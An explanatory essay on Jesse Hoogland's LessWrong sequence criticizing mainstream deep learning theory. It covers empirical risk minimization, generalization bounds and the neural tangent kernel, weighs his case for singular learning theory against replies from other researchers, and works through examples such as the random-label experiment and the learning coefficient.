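# Hoogland's "The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'": the case against mainstream learning theory and for singular learning theory

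## The sequence and its first target, empirical risk minimization

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a program that has learned from examples will also do well on new ones. Its classical results come mostly from the 1970s and 1980s and suit small models. They explain much less about neural networks, the systems behind almost all of today's AI. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network with more parameters than examples can memorize every example without learning anything general, and the traditional intuition in statistics was that it would. In practice, large networks usually do well on new data, and researchers still disagree about why.

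*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* is a sequence of four posts by Jesse Hoogland on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Hoogland argues that standard learning theory cannot explain why neural networks succeed because its foundations are wrong. He expects a better theory to develop from singular learning theory (SLT), in which Sumio Watanabe applied algebraic geometry to the statistics of learning.

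### How the posts came about

Hoogland is executive director of Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit he founded with Daniel Murfet. He began the sequence earlier, in the Winter 2022 cohort of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. It is therefore often called the "2022 sequence", although it was published in 2023. The opening post is dated 22 February, and the closing post, on generalization, is dated 30 November in *Singular Learning Theory*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. The posts on empirical risk minimization and on approximation came out in between.

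Hoogland was already an advocate of SLT, having published an enthusiastic introduction to it in January 2023. He says he then worried that he had focused on it too narrowly, searched the rest of learning theory for something useful, and found little. He read mostly university lecture notes and textbooks, which he says represent what a typical course on deep learning theory covers. He is therefore criticizing the theory as it is taught, which can lag behind current research.

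Hoogland (2023) opens the sequence with a sharply critical post of the same title, *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*. He argues that classical theory makes the wrong assumptions, takes the wrong limits, uses the wrong metrics and pursues the wrong objectives. He considers empirical risk minimization, the procedure at the base of the theory, to be the wrong framework. Results on what networks can represent are, in his view, either too general to be useful or about contrived functions that nobody would want to learn. He says generalization theory has "only two tricks", both limited. He is slightly less critical of optimization theory, except for the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a way of treating an extremely wide network as a linear model, which he dismisses in a sentence. He objects most to the field's devotion to bounds (guaranteed upper limits on some kind of error), which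 he thinks serve mainly as "political benchmarks".

Hoogland wanted to save other alignment researchers time, and he said he hoped to provoke people into telling him where he was wrong. A commenter called interstice replied that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that SLT so far did this less well than the NTK. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence and pointed out that this was only part one of six.

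Hoogland published four of the six posts he had announced. The missing two are the post on optimization, where he had meant to argue against the NTK, and the epilogue on what makes SLT different. He made much of the case for SLT in the generalization post instead.

### Risk and the generalization gap

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the basic definitions with mangoes. Someone wants to predict whether a mango at the market is good from two numbers, its colour and its softness, and has already bought and tasted n of them. A candidate rule f turns any pair of numbers x into a verdict. A loss function ℓ compares the verdict with the truth y, and in the simplest case it is 0 for a correct verdict and 1 for a mistake. The *empirical risk*, or training loss, is the average loss on the mangoes already tasted:

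Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The *population risk* R(f) is the average of the same loss over the whole distribution that the mangoes come from. With the 0-or-1 loss, it is the probability that the rule misjudges the next mango. R(f) can't be computed because nobody knows the distribution. The usual alternative is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which fixes a set of candidate rules, the *model class*, and chooses the one with the lowest Rₙ in the hope that its R is low too. The *generalization gap*, R(f) − Rₙ(f), is how much the rule's population risk exceeds its risk on the sample. A rule that misjudges 2% of the tasted mangoes and 10% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points.

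A neural network's model class is the set of all functions it can compute with some setting of its weights. A network with more parameters than training examples is *overparameterized*, as most successful image networks have been.

Theorists like to split the population risk of a trained model f into pieces by comparing it with f*, the best model in the class:

R(f) = [R(f) − Rₙ(f)] + [Rₙ(f) − Rₙ(f*)] + [Rₙ(f*) − R(f*)] + R(f*)

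Everything on the right except R(f) cancels, so the equation holds for any f and f*. The first term is the generalization gap of the trained model. The second is the optimization error, the amount by which training fell short of f* on the training set. The third is the generalization gap of f*, which shrinks as n grows, by the law of large numbers, because f* does not depend on the sample. The last term, R(f*), is the approximation error, which even the best model in the class would make. Hoogland accepts this split and planned his sequence around it.

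The trained model's gap is the difficult part because training picks f after looking at the data, so the law of large numbers for a fixed function does not apply. The classical remedy is to prove *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability over the sample, Rₙ(g) is close to R(g) for every model g in the class at once. The guarantee then holds whichever model training picks. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, where capacity is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. Lower capacity gives a tighter guarantee.

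### What the random-label experiment ruled out

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how flexible ordinary networks are. The paper, which Hoogland dates to 2018, won a best-paper award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2017. The researchers took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained standard image networks on the result without changing any settings. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. In both cases the labels no longer had any connection with the pictures, so there was no relationship between them to learn.

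The networks fitted them anyway. These are the results with all explicit regularization (the usual devices against memorization) switched off:

| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

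Test accuracy on random labels is no better than guessing, which is right one time in ten with ten classes and one time in a thousand with a thousand classes. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The networks could even fit labels on images of pure noise.

A guarantee that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples must be the same for both CIFAR-10 runs, because the runs are identical in all three. It has to cover the random-label run, where the gap is 90 points, so it cannot go below 90 points for the true-label run, where the actual gap is 14. This makes guarantees based on the standard measures of capacity vacuous, along with those based on some measures of how stable a training algorithm is. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the experiment also undercuts the idea that training only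 reaches a small, simple part of the model class, because the ordinary training algorithm found the memorizing weights.

Explicit regularization does not make the classical explanation work either. On CIFAR-10, turning off random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the small Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points, but a network that classifies 60% of images correctly among a thousand categories has still learned a great deal. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

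None of this refutes a theorem, because the classical guarantee covers every possible distribution of data, and a class too rich for such a guarantee may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice. Bounds that take the particular data into account were still possible, and theorists moved on to those.

A reader of the generalization post remarked that the worry about overly expressive models was old, and that Leo Breiman had discussed it in 2001 in connection with methods such as random forests. Hoogland replied that he too was surprised by the paper's impact, given how long the ideas had been around. Zhang and colleagues credit earlier work showing that networks can represent any labelling of a finite sample, and add a construction that needs fewer weights: a two-layer network with 2n + d weights is enough for n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with images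 cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, far fewer than the roughly 1.65 million in the small Inception. Memorizing weights were therefore already known to exist, and the paper's new finding was that ordinary training reaches them easily.

### The case against empirical risk minimization

In the second post, Hoogland goes beyond that experiment and claims that ERM is a confused way to set up the problem.

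He begins with probability. Suppose each observed y equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The probability of the whole dataset is then proportional to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / 2σ²). If the loss is the squared error, the sum in the exponent is just n·Rₙ(f), which gives

−log p(data | f) = (n / 2σ²) · Rₙ(f) + constant

The function with the lowest empirical risk is thus the one that makes the data most probable. Statisticians used to derive the loss from a noise model, whereas ERM starts with the loss. The assumptions behind the loss (independent samples, outputs scattered around some deterministic function) are then left unstated. Hoogland thinks this causes confusion when the samples are not independent or the task is to predict a distribution over next words.

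Hoogland concedes that choosing loss functions freely has produced better systems than agonizing over their justification, and that anyone who derives a bound has to bring the distribution back in. In a footnote he admits to picking on one set of lecture notes, by Matus Telgarsky, that hides the probabilities more than most do. Sterkenburg and colleagues, by contrast, state the assumption of independent samples from an unknown distribution before they define risk. *Empirical Risk Minimization is an Incomplete Inductive Principle*, a Microsoft Research note, makes a complaint similar to Hoogland's, that ERM uses the loss but ignores the sampling distribution. According to the note, ERM is equivalent to Bayesian decision theory with one particular prior. That looks like an unstated assumption, which is a milder fault than confusion.

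Hoogland next claims that risk discards information. Suppose a classifier gets half the examples right on a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A second classifier that always gives the opposite answer also gets half right, so the two have equal risk but disagree on every input. Hoogland suggests measuring more quantities than risk, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature as well as its energy. The size of the weights would be one such quantity.

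The example is correct, but it depends on the classifiers being inaccurate. Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so two classifiers that each err on 1% of inputs can disagree on at most 2%. Hoogland makes the same point more generally: near the lowest achievable risk, functions with similar risk must be similar. This holds only for inputs from the distribution that defines the risk, so two models with excellent scores can still behave quite differently on other inputs.

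His argument about uniform convergence is weaker. Hoogland complains that classical theorists settled by default on the sup-norm, which measures the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any input. They could instead, for example, average the differences according to how often each input occurs, and the choice affects how learning behaves as data accumulate. But uniform convergence, as Sterkenburg and colleagues define it, requires the gap between Rₙ(g) and R(g) to be small for every model g in the class, which doesn't involve comparing two functions input by input. Some proofs do use sup-norm distances to cover a large class with finitely many representatives, but a theorist can often use a different norm there.

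Finally, Hoogland criticizes the pursuit of bounds itself. Tight upper bounds on every part of the error would tell us a lot about the trained function, since low-risk functions resemble each other. But the random-label experiment showed that tight bounds for whole classes of networks were out of reach. Hoogland would rather have theorists calculate what physicists calculate, above all the partition function, a weighted sum over all the states a system can be in. Both averages and bounds can be derived from it. He acknowledges that the physicist's calculation treats states of equal energy as equally likely, whereas real training algorithms favour some weights over others with the same loss.

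### Pathak's defence and Hoogland's concession

The best reply came from Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on ERM and its variants. He objects to calling ERM a framework for learning. Theoretical computer scientists define a problem before solving it, and here the problem was PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which is to find, with high probability, a model whose error is close to the best available, whatever the distribution of the data. Pathak considers ERM an elegant solution to that problem. He says theorists have always considered it debatable whether PAC learning captures learning in the real world, chiefly because it requires success even on the worst possible distribution, and he grants that neural networks work in cases where PAC learning provably cannot.

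On probability, he appeals to a maxim of Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the field, that one should not solve a harder, more general problem on the way to the one that matters. Someone who wants predictions need not model the entire joint distribution of inputs and outputs. A deterministic predictor can still take chance into account, because the odds determine which fixed answer is best. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads at random on 70% of tosses is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

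In Hoogland's example of next-word prediction, the output should itself be a set of probabilities, so the coin argument does not apply. ERM can still handle this case. The model becomes a function from a text to a list of probabilities, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the word that actually came next, and minimizing the average loss is again maximum likelihood. I think Pathak is right about the substance here, which leaves Hoogland with a complaint about presentation.

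Hoogland agreed with everything Pathak had written. He called the post outdated, said it was "trying a little too hard to be provocative", and added that the generalization post had held up much better.

Hoogland received early advice that might have brought out such objections sooner. Under the opening post, Daniel Paleka told him that LessWrong readers could not properly judge the technical claims, and that he should write a paper and submit it where machine learning theorists would see it. Hoogland answered that he planned a "more technical and diplomatic version" after the first pass. No such version appears on the sequence's page or in LessWrong's index of posts on SLT, which has entries up to September 2026, although a paper published elsewhere could be missing from both. Pathak found the ERM post by chance while clicking through old links about SLT.

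## Approximation theorems, generalization bounds and the neural tangent kernel

Pathak's objections are to how learning theory sets up its problem. The rest of Hoogland's criticism is about the theory's results, starting with those on approximation error.

### What networks can represent

The best-known result of this kind is the universal approximation theorem, which says that a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units. In *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, Hoogland points out that Karl Weierstrass proved the same of polynomials in 1885. A big enough lookup table would do as well, so the theorem can't explain why networks do better than polynomials or lookup tables. It also puts no limit on how many units a network might need.

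To limit the number of units a network needs, theorists have to assume something about the target function. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that the number of units needed for a mean squared error of ε grows only in proportion to C²/ε, where C measures how strongly the target oscillates. But C can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of inputs.

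None of this involves depth, but depth-separation theorems do. They construct functions that deep networks can represent with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. Matus Telgarsky's example is a sawtooth built from a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Two ReLU units (units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise) can compute this function. Applying it k times in a row produces 2ᵏ straight segments with 2k units in k layers. A network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units can produce at most m + 1 segments. For k = 20, the deep network needs 40 units and the shallow one needs more than a million.

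The theorem is correct, but practical tasks don't require a network to learn a sawtooth with half a million teeth. Hoogland adds that training often fails to find such fractal-like functions, even in networks that could represent them.

Hoogland does keep this literature's guess that real target functions are mostly smooth, which would suit ReLU networks because they fit slowly varying functions easily. He is careful with this point, because a different activation function can remove the preference for smoothness without hurting performance on some image tasks, and because shallow networks have the preference too. He relies more on compositionality. An arbitrary yes-or-no function of n binary inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to write down. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 2⁷⁸⁴ bits, more than the observable universe could hold. Any function that a machine can learn must therefore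 have a lot of structure. Often it breaks down into small steps, as adding a long column of numbers comes down to adding two numbers repeatedly. Depth helps a network carry out steps in sequence, and width helps with steps that can run in parallel.

Hoogland concedes that this amounts to "forcing opportunistic assumptions onto the real-world". Many theorists are looking in this direction anyway. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) include a theory of natural data among the ten open problems in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and they think structure common to images and text partly explains why the same training method works on both.

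### Counting the functions in a class

The simplest generalization bound covers a model class F with finitely many functions and a loss between 0 and 1. For one function fixed in advance, the probability that its population risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one function in F is at most |F| times as large. Setting |F|·exp(−2nε²) equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for n gives

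n ≥ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

With that many examples, the gap is below ε for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

A small network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|F| is about 22.2 million. For a gap of at most 5 percentage points, ε is 0.05 and 2ε² is 0.005, so the formula requires about 4.4 billion examples. (The choice of δ hardly matters, since a 5% failure probability adds only about 600.) CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, which by the same formula are enough for a 5-point guarantee only if the network has at most eleven weights.

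When a class contains infinitely many functions, ln|F| has to be replaced by another measure. The classical one is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points that aren't in a row into any two groups, but no set of four points can be split in every way, so the VC dimension of lines is three. The number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Networks that can fit arbitrary labels on their whole training set have a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the bound is useless for them. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class fits random plus and minus signs on average, fails for the same reason.

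### Measures of a single network

Since bounds for whole classes were hopeless, theorists turned to properties of the particular network that training produced. One is the margin, the distance between the training examples and the boundary at which the network changes its answer. Others are flatness (how little the loss rises when the weights shift slightly), stability (how little the model changes when one example is removed from the training set) and compressibility. Hoogland sees all of these as forms of robustness to noise and thinks theorists have oversold robustness as a stand-in for generalization.

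Hoogland's strongest example is flatness. The idea, which dates from the 1990s, is that if small changes to the weights do no harm, the weights can be written with few digits, and a network that simple should generalize. Experiments in 2017 found that training on small batches led to flatter minima and better test results. But multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing those coming out by ten changes the curvature of the loss without changing the network's function, so raw flatness can't be what makes networks generalize. Researchers then devised measures that ignore such rescaling. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that even these measures correlated poorly, and sometimes negatively, with generalization in transformers (the architecture behind language models) on larger datasets.

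That was strong evidence when Hoogland wrote, and it still rules out flatness as a general measure. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the rescaling problem but denies that the link between flatness and generalization is a coincidence, because flatter solutions tend to be easier to compress. Simon and colleagues consider the question open and ask why steering training towards low curvature sometimes improves generalization.

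A result that predates the sequence strengthens the case against uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained small networks on growing numbers of handwritten digits. Test error fell as the training set grew, but several of the newer generalization bounds rose, including ones that used the size of the trained weights and the margins.

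They also built an example in which the whole approach must fail. Each input to a linear classifier has a few coordinates that carry the signal and a great many that carry random noise. After one step of training, the classifier has learned the signal and memorized the noise in its training examples. On new inputs the noise is independent, so its effects cancel and the classifier is nearly always right. But if the noise in every training example is reversed and the signal is kept, the classifier gets every example wrong, even though the reversed dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence would require empirical and population risk to be close on nearly all datasets, for every classifier that training might produce, but here the empirical risk on the reversed dataset is 100% and the population risk is close to zero.

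This gap is in the harmless direction, with more errors on the sample than in the population. But Nagarajan and Kolter show that many bounds that seem to cover only the harmful direction have the same weakness. Restricting the class to the accurate classifiers that training outputs does not help, because the example already does that.

### Bounds that are no longer vacuous

Another family of bounds has done much better. Before seeing any data, someone assigns each possible model h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

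R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

again for a loss between 0 and 1. Equal weights, P(h) = 1/|F|, give back the finite-class bound above. Unequal weights allow for a preference. If P(h) is larger for models with short descriptions, a model that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P(h)) of at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C, however enormous the class it came from. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network compresses to 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed gap is about 12 percentage points. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from one model to a probability distribution over models, and the penalty becomes the distance of that distribution from the prior.

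Wilson builds his argument on these bounds. The basic ideas are decades old, and he holds that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. In his view, a learner needs a very flexible class of functions and a soft preference for the simple ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that rises steeply for the higher powers. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. Similar polynomials of higher degree can even fit pure noise. The same bounds distinguish true labels from random ones, because a network that has memorized random labels won't compress. Wilson cites a 2022 bound that puts the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights at no more than 16.6%.

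Hoogland knew that some bounds for image networks were no longer vacuous, but he called them far from tight. Within about a month of his last post, Lotfi, Finzi and Wilson (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They let training change the weights only within a small, randomly chosen set of directions, so that a short file could record the result. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, say that the necessary compression, more than a hundredfold, "cripples model performance". The bounds required this much compression partly because they counted whole documents as data points, and language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents.

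*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead, which makes n vastly larger. Finzi and colleagues tightened this approach for models with about one weight per twenty training tokens, the ratio that makes the best use of a computing budget. In a typical case, they guarantee a gap of at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats and blind guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative, but it allows a loss almost twice the training loss. The bound also shrinks as models grow, because storing weights at lower precision harms larger models less and their loss varies less from token to token. It covers only newly drawn next tokens after passages from the training text, not new documents.

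*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a bound based on the number of active internal features, roughly ten thousand, instead of the number of weights. For the small model GPT-2, the bound guarantees a loss below 14.84 bits, while guessing gives a loss of 15.62 and the measured loss is 7.37. The bound becomes vacuous when the calibration sample is reduced from 200,000 to 32,000.

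Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtain bounds much closer to measured performance. They trained a copy of a language model with four billion weights by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then trained a second copy of the original model to imitate the first, adjusting only a handful of numbers and rounding each to one of five values. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 points of this compressed copy's score, and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

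These results refute the claim that bounds for systems of interest are always vacuous, but Hoogland's complaint that such bounds don't explain generalization mostly holds. Zhu and colleagues stress that their bound depends only on the model's compressed size and its score on the training problems, however the model was produced. The bound can therefore certify a model without anyone understanding its training, but for the same reason it can't explain why training found a model that generalizes. It also counts only the size of the final adjustment and takes the four billion pretrained weights as given, so it leaves out most of what the model learned. And it holds only for new problems from the same distribution.

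Compression bounds explain why a compressible network with low training loss must generalize, but not why training finds compressible networks. Wilson's partial answer is that simple solutions take up far more of the space of weights than overfitted ones do. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they reached a low training loss, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. He says it is an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased toward simple solutions.

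### The neural tangent kernel

Hoogland's whole case against the NTK in the published posts is the line "the NTK is bad. Get over it." But a good argument against it can be made, starting from how the kernel arises.

Let f(x; θ) be a network whose weights θ start at random values θ₀. If training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order approximation is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

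Here ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of the input x. Training it on squared error in small steps is a solved problem, and the network's architecture matters only through its initial outputs and the kernel

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how similar two inputs are. At every moment the prediction at x changes in proportion to −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), so each training example corrects the predictions at inputs similar to it. The similarities themselves never change.

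Whether a wide network behaves like this depends on how its output scales with width. Consider one hidden layer of N units,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

where σ is the unit's response and aⱼ and wⱼ are its outgoing and incoming weights, all of ordinary size at the start. The factor 1/√N keeps the initial output at ordinary size too, because N random terms with mixed signs add up to about √N. The same factor appears in the gradient, so over the course of training each weight moves by about 1/√N. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01. Each unit then changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01, and since the changes all push in a useful direction, 10,000 of them add up to about 1. The output has changed a great deal while no single unit has changed noticeably. As N grows, the movement of each weight goes to zero, in both layers alike, and the kernel stays where it started.

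If the scaling factor is 1/N instead of 1/√N and the learning rate grows in proportion to N, each of the 10,000 units contributes only a ten-thousandth of its response. Its weights then have to move by about 1, as much as their original size, to change the output by 1. The units come to respond to different things than they did at the start, and the kernel changes with them. Theorists call this the *mean-field* limit, because they can describe how the whole population of units evolves without following each one. They call the kernel limit "lazy" and the mean-field limit "rich".

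The difference is visible in ordinary finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a 200-unit network learns to imitate a three-unit network. When the larger network's output has a small multiplier, its weights grow and gather around the three directions the smaller network uses. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss still falls but the weights barely move.

This is why the NTK fails as a theory of deep learning. If a target function depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, a network that can learn those directions provably needs fewer examples than any fixed-kernel method. The NTK therefore overestimates how much data real networks need, and it does not explain how they form internal representations.

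Given the structure of the data, theorists can use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to predict the test error of a linearized network accurately. The NTK also reproduces double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning a language model, which changes the weights only a little, is close to linear. The commenter who told Hoogland that the NTK predicted real networks better than SLT therefore had some evidence, though these results don't cover feature learning.

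### From the kernel to "learning mechanics"

The failure of the NTK also led to a practical method for tuning large networks. Greg Yang and colleagues developed a framework called Tensor Programs and used it to work out how the initial weights and learning rates should scale with width. They found that the scalings under which training neither explodes nor stalls are all either lazy or rich, and they named the rich one the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, but under μP it stays nearly constant, as experiments with transformers confirmed. Engineers can therefore tune a small model at lower cost and use the same settings on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory describes infinite width and does not fully explain why the settings transfer so well at the widths people use.

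Simon and colleagues use μP as one of their main pieces of evidence for an emerging theory they call *learning mechanics*. It would describe training through a few aggregate quantities and predict typical behaviour, whereas classical theory gives guarantees for the worst case. Hoogland asked for much the same when he wanted theorists to calculate as physicists do. Simon and colleagues regard the SLT community as pursuing the same goal with different tools. Their own programme is far from finished. For instance, nobody can yet calculate in advance, for realistic networks, the exponents of the predictable curves along which loss falls as models grow.

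Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Quick Paper Review*, was unimpressed at first. He thought the paper argued more convincingly that some theory would exist than that it would be useful. He wrote that one could find μP by experiment or from a toy model, and that engineers had told him this kind of academic theory had not helped them with language models. He also objected that learning mechanics doesn't try to uncover the algorithm a particular network has learned.

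A few days later, after more reading and some conversations, Chan wrote that he had perhaps been too harsh. He had thought of Tensor Programs as the work of one brilliant person, but now saw that it had grown out of earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks. He credited the mean-field tradition with cumulative progress and with predictions confirmed in practice. He used to suggest SLT as one possibility when mathematically minded newcomers asked him what to study, and he now plans to suggest mean-field theory and Tensor Programs first. He still considers the random-label experiment and Nagarajan and Kolter's result damning for the older generalization bounds, and he sees nothing in the mean-field work that solves the puzzle they raised.

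## Singular learning theory as the proposed replacement

Hoogland expects SLT to solve that puzzle. Classical bounds cover a whole model class, and many of the newer ones cover a single trained network. SLT compares regions of weights within one class by how well the best weights in each region fit the data and how complex the region is. Complexity here depends on the shape of the loss around those weights.

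### Singular models and the learning coefficient

A statistical model is *regular* if different weights always give different functions and any small change in the weights has a proportionate effect on the function. Otherwise, it is *singular*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explains that whatever a neural network's weights are, they can move in some directions without changing what the network computes.

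Some of these directions are always present, such as rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Hoogland's January 2023 introduction to SLT, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, puts more emphasis on directions that exist only at particular weight settings. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A network can gain or lose such directions during training, so the number of weights that affect the output can also change.

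The learning coefficient λ measures that freedom. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest achievable. Watanabe showed that, as ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the *multiplicity*, is a whole number. (The theorem requires a loss that a power series can describe near every point.) Leaving aside the logarithm, each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to pick out weights that good. A small λ means that nearly perfect weights are plentiful.

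If a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is a² + b², the weights with loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. This is the regular case, in which λ is always half the number of parameters. If the loss is instead a²b², as it is when the model f(x) = abx is trained to fit the zero function, it is zero along both axes. The weights with loss below ε then form a cross with area 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For ε = 0.0001, the cross covers 5.6% of the square and the disc less than 0.01%.

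### From volume to prediction error

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and raises or lowers it according to how probable that setting makes the data. The result is the posterior. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the probability that the region, weighted by the prior, assigns to the data, so the posterior concentrates where F is lowest. After n examples, weights whose loss is above the region's minimum L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The region's total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) · V(1/n), and taking minus the logarithm gives

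F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. L is now the average negative log probability per example. In a regular model with d parameters, λ log n equals (d/2) log n, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard way of penalizing models for their size.

Hoogland's generalization post reverses the sign of the last term in one of its formulas. It also describes λ as the largest value found among the best-fitting weights, when it should be the smallest. The volume shrinks most slowly near the weights where this value is smallest, so for small ε nearly all the volume is there.

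The formula also predicts performance on new data. Adding one example raises F by exactly the learner's loss in predicting it. Since log(n+1) − log n is about 1/n, the expected loss on a new example is about L + λ/n. A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so with 50,000 examples the second term would be 10 nats. For a singular model of the same size with λ = 500, it would be only 0.01 nats.

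These figures are for a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior. Drawing one network from the posterior is closer to normal practice, and it adds ν/n to the error. Here ν, the *singular fluctuation*, depends on how much the posterior's networks disagree about the training examples. Hoogland values these results because they predict the error itself, whereas most of learning theory only gives an upper bound on it.

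### Choosing between two regions

Suppose one region of weights has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and another fits better but is more complex, with L = 0.10 and λ = 50. Ignoring multiplicities and constants, their free energies after 10,000 examples are about 1,192 and 1,461, so the simpler region is far more probable. After 100,000 examples they are about 11,115 and 10,576, so the more accurate region is far more probable. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, at about n = 42,600. The change is abrupt, with the odds going from more than 8,000 to 1 for the simpler region a thousand examples before that point to more than 8,000 to 1 against it a thousand examples after.

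Hoogland concludes that singular Bayesian learners balance fit against complexity automatically, without an added complexity penalty, and take on more complexity as the data come to justify it. He says this explains why they can generalize. He admits that it doesn't explain why any low-loss weights have low λ. That must depend on what natural data are like and what is special about neural networks.

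### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse (2023), who had worked on generalization, made the main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, published eleven days before Hoogland's post. He accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain generalization. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and on which function each setting of the weights produces. But SLT's theorems hold for almost any prior and a huge range of mappings from weights to functions, including ones that make the learner prefer complicated functions.

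Skalse's example is a fourth-degree polynomial with 15 weights, whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five weights. He claims that a complicated polynomial can have a lower λ in this model than a simple one, but every polynomial in the model has λ = 5/2, because each coefficient contributes 1/2 regardless of its target value or the number of weights in its product. Only the multiplicities differ, and they affect only the much smaller log log n term. Murfet said at the time that he wasn't sure which of the polynomials had the lower λ.

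A smaller example that does make the point is f(x) = a + (1 − b²)x, with squared loss and standard Gaussian inputs. If the true function is x, the loss is a² + b⁴ and λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the true function is zero, b has to be 1 or −1, the loss near either point is about a² + 4(|b| − 1)², and λ = 1. The function x has the lower λ, although zero is simpler by any ordinary standard. Replacing 1 − b² with b² in the model swaps the two values of λ.

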